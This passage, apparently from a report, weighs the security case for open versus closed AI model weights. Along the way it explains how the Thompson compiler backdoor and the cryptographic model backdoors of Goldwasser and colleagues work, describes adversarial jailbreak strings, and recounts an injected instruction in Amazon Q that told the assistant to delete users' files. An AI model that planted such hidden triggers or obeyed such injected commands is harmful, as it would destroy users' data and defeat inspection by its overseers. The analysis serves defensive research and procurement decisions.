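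Anderson's most worrying example has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, so there is roughly one chance in a thousand that the attacker's bug is among them. If everyone searches five times faster, the attacker needs only 200 hours, while the defender's chance of having removed that bug rises to about one in 200. Practically all the benefit of faster searching goes to the attacker.

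Language models may well resemble this example, since a fraudster can word a forged staff note in countless ways. But the bugs are not independent, so a good fix may stop thousands of wordings and a good attack may reveal many others. Anderson describes how one set of attacks led to others on the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. Few outsiders paid attention to these processors for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology soon lost most of its value. Obscurity had protected the processors until then, but it had also kept away people who might have improved them.

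### Why weights are not source code

Anderson's equivalence also needs access to help both sides by the same factor. This is plausible for source code, but less so for weights.

An engineer who wants to know how the billing system limits refunds can find the rule in its source code, change £20 to £15 and check that nothing else has changed. A language model's weights contain no line that states the rule. A model with 70 billion weights is completely open to inspection in the sense that anyone can print every number. But reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years and would not show how the model handles refunds, because no single number means anything alone. The model computes its answer to a refund request through billions of multiplications, and many of the same numbers also help it answer questions about router settings.

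A model's weights are hard to read, like the machine code that a computer runs. But machine code comes from source code that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote down a model's rules before training. The training code only specifies how to adjust the weights, and the code that runs the finished model reveals little about what it has learned. Schneier therefore looks for the equivalent of source code in the training data.

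The difference between software and AI models matters most when someone tries to fix a flaw. Seger and colleagues observe that a software patch is usually fairly easy to write and fully solves the problem. Developers of an AI model, however, may not be able to locate the cause of a failure or completely remove a bias the model learned from its training data. They can train the model further, but then they have to test whether the flaw is gone and whether anything else has changed.

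Attackers can use a model's weights without understanding them, because a program can calculate from the weights which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Defenders can find the strings with the same calculation, but there is no faulty line of code for them to correct. In the extended formula, d is probably smaller than a for this sort of flaw.

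For abilities that appear only after further training, access to the weights may help defenders more. Even Seger and colleagues, who are sceptical of open release, think openness is more useful for studying complex safety problems like these than for finding ordinary bugs.

Safeguards outside the model are ordinary code, so anyone can read and repair them, but anyone who runs their own copy can also delete them. According to Seger and colleagues, deleting one line of code was enough to remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

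### Flaws that inspection cannot reveal

The arguments so far concern honest developers and accidental flaws. A company may also want to know whether someone introduced a flaw deliberately.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that reading source code can't settle this. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Thompson's attack works as follows:

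1. He alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a back door.
2. He alters it again so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to the new version.
3. He compiles this compiler once and then deletes the alterations from its source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, and anyone may read it. But the compiled compiler still adds the back door to the login program, and it copies this behavior into every new compiler built with it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

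Programmers have since found a partial answer, described in the notes to an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture. They can compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and use the result to check the suspect one. A company that downloads an AI model can't confirm just by reading the developer's published data and training code that they produced the model's weights. The equivalent check would be to rerun the training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at around $6 million, and leading models now cost far more. Even a rerun with the same data and code will often produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch would prove little.

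Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that backdoors in machine learning models can be undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the classifier and secretly sells applicants instructions for altering a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

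One of Goldwasser and colleagues' two methods works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a component that changes the classifier's decision if it finds a valid signature hidden in the small details of an application. A tester with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor this way is too. They also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by the customer. However, an inspector with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

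The other method also defeats white-box inspection. It applies to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features, in which the training program draws random numbers to determine which features of the input the model will use, then learns how much weight to give each one. The firm uses the correct data and otherwise follows the correct procedure, but it draws the random numbers from a distribution that hides a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern, the firm can flip the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. An inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers still can't tell the model from a clean one in any practical amount of time.

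The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Roughly, the problem is to distinguish random-looking data with a hidden pattern from data without one. Nobody has proved that it is hard, but an efficient way to solve it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither white-box proof covers large language models, and both require a dishonest trainer, but they rule out any general guarantee that a company with the weights and data can find whatever is hidden in a model.

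Control over the training process would help. This backdoor would fail if the bank had supplied the random numbers, or if the firm could prove that it had drawn them honestly. Such proofs take much more computing than the training alone, and they don't help when the bank also relies on the firm to decide how to train the model. The bank could also add random noise to each application, which can drown out the tiny alterations, but it has to know roughly how large they are.

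A more recent theorem is more favourable to inspectors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, for instance by labelling every message that contains a certain trigger as deserving a refund. The attack works only if the model learns to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger too, so the attacker cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

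However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. The broadband company might collect some from its logs, but only after a run of strange refunds. The argument also depends on the defender knowing the training procedure, which is a reason for developers to publish their training code as well as the weights.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict Goldwasser's, because the dishonest firm in Goldwasser's theorem tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. Inspection therefore offers more protection against an outsider who slips bad examples into an honest developer's data than against a dishonest developer. Against a dishonest developer, a company can only follow the suggestion at the start of Thompson's lecture that it is perhaps "more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

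### Marginal risk and the policy positions

The policy debate is mostly about people who download models to do harm. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing technology make possible. Showing that an open model can describe a dangerous virus isn't enough if the same description is on Wikipedia. They set out six steps for assessing a given misuse and apply them to two cases.

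| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, though the software is widespread |
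| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models | Many real cases; open models make it much easier for non-experts |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Existing models will remain in misuse whatever happens to new ones |

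They judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. This explains some of the disagreement, since different studies had covered different steps. It doesn't show that the dangers were imaginary, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that it does. Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but their finding of considerable marginal risk from fake images goes against that interest.

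The February 2024 verdict on software flaws is outdated because AI agents have since learned to find previously unknown flaws. The assumption in step 6 also looks weaker after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when restrictions on closed models hindered the defenders. These developments raise both the estimated risk of open models and their value to defenders. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh that risk against that value, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

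Seger and colleagues start from the most capable models and reach a more cautious position. They rely on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who listed the factors that decide whether publishing a technology helps attack or defence:

- whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people will work on defences as a result
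- whether good fixes exist
- how easily those fixes spread

Software does well on most of these factors. Attackers can often find its flaws without the source code, patches usually work, and automatic updates deliver them. Models do worse, especially on the last two factors. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models improved. Seger and colleagues, who are similarly tentative on this point, argue that some future models, though not all, will be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and that developers should test what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning before deciding whether to release it.

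For such models they propose ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publication. Developers could give independently chosen auditors access to the weights, pay outsiders who report safety problems, or release a model in stages and watch how people use it. If the vendor picks its own auditors, the customer still has to rely on the vendor's assurances. Anderson had similarly noticed that security evaluators paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attacked the product after its release.

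The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives arguments both for and against open weights. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to advise on it, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues accept that open weights let more people study a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws. They also accept that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which several experiments have tested, and that nobody can recall a model after release. They think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

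One criticism of judging releases by marginal risk, the risk each adds to what already exists, is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 5%, each might pass as a minor change, but together they raise it by 63%. A developer can always point out that a rival's model is nearly as capable. This seems a serious problem if marginal risk is the only test for a release. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a given year, would avoid the problem, but regulators would then have to decide how much total risk to accept.

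Keeping weights closed also has limits. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so withholding a model's weights may delay the spread of its abilities by only months. Weights can also leak. Meta initially gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week it was available to everyone.

The two sides disagree less about accountability than about release. Seger and colleagues want clear laws on who is liable for harm caused by AI systems. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Kapoor and colleagues note that even for ordinary use, developers and deployers have no settled way to divide responsibility for safety. They suggest that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which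 they leave to deployers. The broadband company would then at least know which checks on its refund agent the developer had left to it.

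## The security record of open-source software and AI packages

Anderson's equivalence result holds only under ideal conditions, so the security record of real software is a better guide to what openness achieves. Open-source projects publish their code and its history, so researchers can study how long flaws last and who fixes them.

### Comparing open and closed products

Counts of known flaws can be misleading when used to compare the security of open and closed software. Most publicly known flaws have a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which Schryen (2011) used in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* to compare eight open and nine closed products. Two of them, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 and Mozilla's Firefox 2, came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By early 2009 the catalogue listed 167 flaws in Firefox and only 74 in Internet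 Explorer, but 49 of the Internet Explorer flaws still had no patch, compared with 34 of those in Firefox.

The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people search and how much the vendor publishes, as well as on the quality of the code, so a product with a clean record may be excellent or may not have been examined. Firefox's public code may have helped people find more of its flaws. Vendors can also fix flaws without telling anyone. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes this as more common for proprietary software.

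Schryen therefore also measured the share of known flaws that vendors had left unpatched. In four categories, his sample had one open and one closed product:

| Category | Open product | Closed product |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2: 34 of 167 (20%) | Internet Explorer 7: 49 of 74 (66%) |
| Email | Thunderbird 1: 6 of 110 (5%) | Outlook Express 6: 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Web server | Apache 2: 21 of 80 (26%) | Microsoft IIS 5: 40 of 83 (48%) |
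| Office software | OpenOffice 2: 4 of 19 (21%) | Microsoft Office 2003: 4 of 99 (4%) |

Across the whole sample, the median share was 17.6% for open products and 30.4% for closed ones. Schryen still concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open, because the closed products varied so much. Microsoft's products alone ranged from 4% for Office to 66% for its browser. The flaws in open products were also slightly less severe, but chance could explain the difference.

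The study covered only 17 products, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for open software, and no open product did nearly as badly as Microsoft's browser. But the results give the broadband company little reason to trust a product because of its licence alone. The vendor's record of fixing that product is more informative.

### Whether more people make code safer

From Raymond's claim that many eyes make bugs shallow, one might expect files that more developers work on to have fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Meneely extended the work to the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*. He used each project's change log to count the developers who had changed each file before a release,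 then checked which files needed a security fix afterwards.

Files changed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, the opposite of what the slogan suggests. Kernel files that later needed a security fix had 5.0 developers on average, compared with 2.2 for the others. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. PHP and Wireshark showed the same pattern. According to slides by Williams (2020), files with six or more developers were four times as likely to have a vulnerability.

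This doesn't mean that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. The vulnerable kernel files had also been changed 14.2 times on average, against 4.0 for the others, and every change is a chance to make a mistake. Important files probably attract more developers and more attackers. Meneely counted people who changed the code, whereas Raymond's claim also covers people who only test or read it.

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing Raymond's claim by studying code reviewers on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, but files whose reviewers had experience of security fixes were less likely to be. Reviewers' security experience may therefore matter more than their number.

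### How long flaws survive in public

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and measured the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. For 1,171 of the vulnerabilities, other people had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. For the rest, the researchers estimated the date of that change from the history of the code around the fix. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancel out in an average over many flaws.

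On average, a flaw stayed in the code for about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, nearly five for the Linux kernel and seven for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve. Half the flaws were gone within about 2.9 years, but more than a third lasted longer than the overall average.

These figures include only flaws that have been found. They can't show whether closed software does better, because outsiders can't see its change logs. Flaws also tend to be older in projects with older code, since a flaw can't be older than the code it is in, so the figures don't show that Chromium's reviewers are more than three times as good as OpenSSL's.

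The average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it less likely that this rise comes from developers introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, because that should have changed the shape of the curve and didn't. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that the OpenBSD operating system became less vulnerable over 22 years and Firefox over nine, although newer code was not necessarily safer. Long inspection seems to help, but it takes years, and companies replace AI models much faster than that.

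### Heartbleed

The best-known failure of public inspection is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. At the end of 2011, OpenSSL's developers added a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But the new code didn't check the stated length against the real one. An attacker who overstated the length could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, including passwords and the secret keys that protected the site.

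A German doctoral student wrote the feature, and one of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed it without noticing the missing check. The fix was a few lines long. Anyone could have read the code, and a large share of the world's secure websites depended on it, yet nobody reported the flaw for more than two years, until a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently in spring 2014. The average OpenSSL flaw in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data lasted about three times as long.

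OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, on why such flaws had lasted: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies paid for work on neglected projects. Google and the OpenBSD developers each made their own version of OpenSSL and removed code they considered unsafe. Customers of a closed library could not have done this. But these organizations had the same right to change the code before Heartbleed, and they used it only after the crisis.

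### XZ Utils

Ten years after Heartbleed, which was an accident, somebody deliberately put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of open-source file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years, largely alone and without pay. From 2021, a person using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which now look like part of the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer.

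In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that no reviewer could read. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, which Linux distributors download and build. Someone who read every line of source code in the repository would therefore have missed the attack. Thompson had warned in 1984 that a program can contain things its source code doesn't show, and the XZ Utils backdoor came close to being a very widespread example.

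Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running tests on a pre-release version of Debian Linux when he noticed that logins took about half a second too long and used too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, found the backdoor and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Distributors quickly withdrew the two versions, which had mostly reached test releases of Linux.

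Openness made it much easier for Freund to trace the problem to its source. He had no connection with XZ Utils, but he could follow the problem through the login program, the library and the package without asking a vendor for access. It was still largely luck that he was using that version and cared about a half-second delay. Openness had also given the attacker a way in, since anyone can volunteer to help a tired maintainer.

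Closed vendors are vulnerable to similar attacks. In 2020, intruders added a backdoor to the American company SolarWinds' closed network software during the build process, and up to 18,000 customers installed the official update. An outsider caught this backdoor too. The security firm FireEye found it while investigating a break-in on its own network, about nine months after the first infected updates. Two such different cases can't show that open projects catch backdoors faster, but they suggest that companies need to check the package they install as well as the source code.

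### Model files and AI packages

Even an AI model's weights file can be dangerous. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it, so a company that downloads a model for testing may be attacked before the testing begins. Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two that the site's scanner had missed.

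Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only the numbers and some descriptive text. The broadband company should insist on it wherever possible, since it removes this type of attack. It doesn't make the model itself trustworthy, because a safetensors file can still hold weights with a hidden behaviour from training, and some models also need extra code that the company has to download and run.

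Attackers have also slipped malicious changes into the software around AI models, as happened with XZ Utils. In July 2025 an intruder added a malicious instruction to the public code of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, and Amazon included it in an official release. The instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon reported that a mistake in the attacker's code had stopped the instruction from working. Anyone could have seen the change before the release, but evidently nobody who saw it reported it in time.

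A more serious attack in March 2026 targeted LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many AI models. Attackers used the project's stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the main site for Python packages. These versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. As with XZ Utils, the shipped package differed from the public repository, so reading the repository would not have revealed the attack. The credentials had apparently leaked through a compromised version of Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

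A developer noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code made his computer run out of memory, and PyPI blocked the package within hours. Some companies had LiteLLM on their systems only because another AI tool depended on it. The broadband company could be in the same position, since its refund agent might use hundreds of packages that nobody at the company has heard of.

### Signatures, reproducible builds and inventories

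Software suppliers offer several kinds of technical evidence about their packages, but each is evidence of something narrower than overall safety, as the XZ Utils case shows.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Would it have exposed the XZ backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The file came from the holder of a particular key, and nobody has changed it since | No. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and signed the releases |
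| Reproducible build | Independent people who build the same source get an identical program | Only if they had built from the public repository and compared the result with the shipped version |
| Component inventory | Which packages and versions a product contains, if the list is complete | No, but it would have helped a company find its affected machines |

Model signing applies the first idea to weights. The Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation publishes a tool for it. If the broadband company downloads a signed model from a mirror site, it can confirm that the weights match those the developer released. The signature protects against tampering after the developer signs the model, but the developer can also sign a backdoored model. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature.

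Signatures are more useful if they also record how the supplier built the file. The malicious LiteLLM versions had not come through the project's normal release process, so a missing build record could have revealed them, but only if the company's computers reject packages without one. Reproducible builds are harder to apply to models, because repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same weights. They can still cover the ordinary code around a model, including its guardrails.

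A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components a piece of software contains. It helps most once somebody else has found a flaw in one of them, and it doesn't help with flaws that nobody has reported. The morning after the LiteLLM attack, a company with a complete and current inventory could have checked in minutes whether its refund agent was affected, while a company without one might have spent days searching.

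### AI systems that find flaws

Until recently, finding a serious flaw in well-tested code took an expert weeks or months. AI has greatly reduced the effort required. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

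By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. For flaws of all severities, a disclosure dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026) listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches.

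The gap existed partly because many reports were only weeks old. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, had already stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because so many AI-written ones were worthless. By the summer, more of the reports were good, which made them harder to ignore.

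The backlog remained large in the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. The total had grown to 26,153 findings, and maintainers had received about a tenth of them. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even if the higher figure is right, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws reported to them. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

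Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but outsiders can check his figures against the ledger. They can't check the thousands of findings that Anthropic has not disclosed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls this reliance on the company's word "a big problem". Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Independent reviewers with access to the full list could check Anthropic's claims without that risk, and Anthropic already pays outside firms to check individual findings.

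The slow repairs seem to have more to do with staffing than with openness. Firefox's code is as public as a volunteer project's, but Mozilla pays people to work on it, and it fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

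AI also changes how much each repair protects users. Poireault reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept sending in the same flaws. These duplicate reports suggest that attackers with similar tools will find many of those flaws too, so fixing them should protect users better than in Anderson's example of a million rare bugs.

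The fix still has to reach users before an attack does, which is particularly difficult for open projects because they often discuss a problem or publish the corrected code before most users have a new version to install. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these public clues into working attacks. He thinks the traditional practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready now offers less protection, and that projects must release new versions faster. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses the related problem of projects that fix a flaw in the code they are developing but leave it in versions they have already released. Searching for these missing fixes used to be very hard but has become easy, presumably for attackers as well.

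AI can write patches, but half of those tested in one study did not work, according to Bressers (2026), who interviewed a co-author of the study in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Another approach is to send maintainers fewer but better reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub in which people reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This saves maintainers a lot of sorting, but somebody still has to write and test the fixes.

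### Project Lightwell

Between May and July 2026, at least five industry groups announced plans to deal with the backlog. IBM and Red Hat made the largest commitment, launching a subscription service called Project Lightwell in May. Red Hat put the commitment at $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers, with banks such as Citi and JPMorganChase among the first users.

Suppose the broadband company's billing system uses a five-year-old version of a Java library, and someone finds a serious flaw in it. The library's maintainers may fix only the newest version. Upgrading could break the billing system, so the company would have to test everything again and might delay the upgrade for months. Lightwell's engineers and AI tools rewrite the fix for the old version, which programmers call backporting. In July, IBM (2026) offered customers more than 6,500 packages repaired this way, each with a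 signature, its source code and an inventory of its components.

A second service, the Clearinghouse, lets companies report flaws and ask for fixes to the versions they use. Its premium tier, which was at first limited to financial firms, can keep a flaw confidential while engineers repair it. In October IBM (2026) announced that Lightwell had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, and that the Clearinghouse was now generally available. The figure comes from the companies themselves. It counts completed fixes, which makes it a better sign than a count of flaws found, but it doesn't show how many customers installed the fixes or how serious the flaws were.

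Lightwell depends on open licences, which let Red Hat repair and redistribute libraries that other people wrote. A third party would need the vendor's permission to sell the same service for a closed product. Lightwell also gives customers someone to contact when a library fails, which volunteer maintainers never promised to provide. But customers have to trust Red Hat to choose which flaws to fix first and to check carefully the patches that AI helped to write. They can inspect the patched source code themselves, though a company able to do this thoroughly would have less need for the subscription.

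Futurum Group's *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source Supply* (2026) warns that such a service could split open source into a trusted tier for paying customers and an unsupported one for everyone else, and concentrate most of the trust in one intermediary. IBM's policy of sending fixes back to the original projects addresses part of this concern. But Rudra's *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (2026) notes that subscribers can install a fix before the original project has accepted it, while everyone else has to wait for an overworked maintainer to review it and release a new version.

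## What open and closed developers disclose

Researchers could measure how long flaws last in the Linux kernel because its developers publish every change they make. Few AI developers publish anything comparable, so a company choosing a model depends largely on what the developer has written about it. Several teams have audited these documents, and their results help show whether developers that release a model's weights also tend to explain how they built it and what risks they found.

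### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about what a company discloses, mostly about its flagship model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort them into three domains:

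- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed training data and the amount of computing power.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself, such as whether the developer tested its risks before release and published the results.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers the model's use, such as whether outsiders have a clear way to report flaws.

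The 2025 edition took the team a year, in four stages:

1. The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering every indicator. Seven agreed. For six others that seemed too important to leave out, the team compiled reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings people checked.
2. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion.
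3. Each company received its draft scores and could object, correct its answers or disclose more. This raised scores by almost ten points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19.
4. The team fixed the final scores and published all 13 reports.

A company earns a point for giving a specific answer, regardless of what the answer reveals. IBM's report gives test results for several kinds of harm, including a score of 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. IBM would have earned the same point with a score of 0.5. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

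The researchers also disclose their own interests. One co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models, and another joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then.

### The December 2025 results

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72 although its flagship model is closed.

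| | Open-weight flagship | Closed flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 (average 81) | Writer 72, Amazon 39 (average 56) |
| Sells to consumers, or to both | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 (average 30) | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 (average 28) |

The five open developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones 35, but much of this difference comes from IBM, without which the open average is 39. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37. If the 13 scores were assigned at random to five "open" and eight "closed" companies, the open group would average at least 50 about 15% of the time. Open developers also get one point automatically, because releasing the weights is itself an indicator. But open developers scored higher on average in the 2023 and 2024 editions too, so the link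 probably isn't pure chance.

Whom a company sells to seems to matter more than whether its weights are public. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Among those nine, the open developers scored barely higher than the closed ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because a company that builds a product on a model, as the broadband company does, takes on the model's risks.

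The size of the models could also explain the pattern. IBM says one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million in total, and Writer gives $7–8 million for its own. Leading models cost far more, and according to Wan and colleagues, developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing power. Google told the team that disclosing such figures could help competitors work out its methods, and that disclosing details of its training data could help people poison the data. Copyright lawsuits give every developer another reason to withhold information about data. IBM showed that full disclosure is possible by earning all 34 upstream points, but it may have had less to lose than other developers.

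### Effort and changes in the index

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six that left their reports to the researchers averaged 25. A company knows things that no outsider can look up, so the scores partly measure how much work each company was willing to do. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the second group, which may have made them look more secretive than they are.

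But this doesn't account for the advantage of open developers. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the open ones averaged 64 and the closed ones 47. Among the rest, the open ones averaged 29 and the closed ones 23. The companies that wrote reports also averaged 4.6 out of six on indicators that anyone can check from outside, such as whether a change log exists, compared with 3.5 for the others. Some companies therefore seem to be more forthcoming in general, as well as more willing to write reports.

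Secrecy grew less in a year than the drop from 58 to 41 suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of them stricter. It also added four companies that all scored 32 or less. The nine companies in both editions lost only about six points on average.

Some companies did stop disclosing some information, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, fell from 60 to 31. Mistral had the largest drop, from 55 to 18, after it replaced an open-weight flagship with a closed one. This is the closest the index comes to a before-and-after test of openness, and it suggests that openness and transparency go together, although Mistral had also stopped writing its own report.

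### What the popular open developers leave out

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary of the index, warns against assuming that a company will be transparent about anything else because it releases weights. The scores on individual topics support this. The table compares the three most influential open developers in the index with three leading closed ones.

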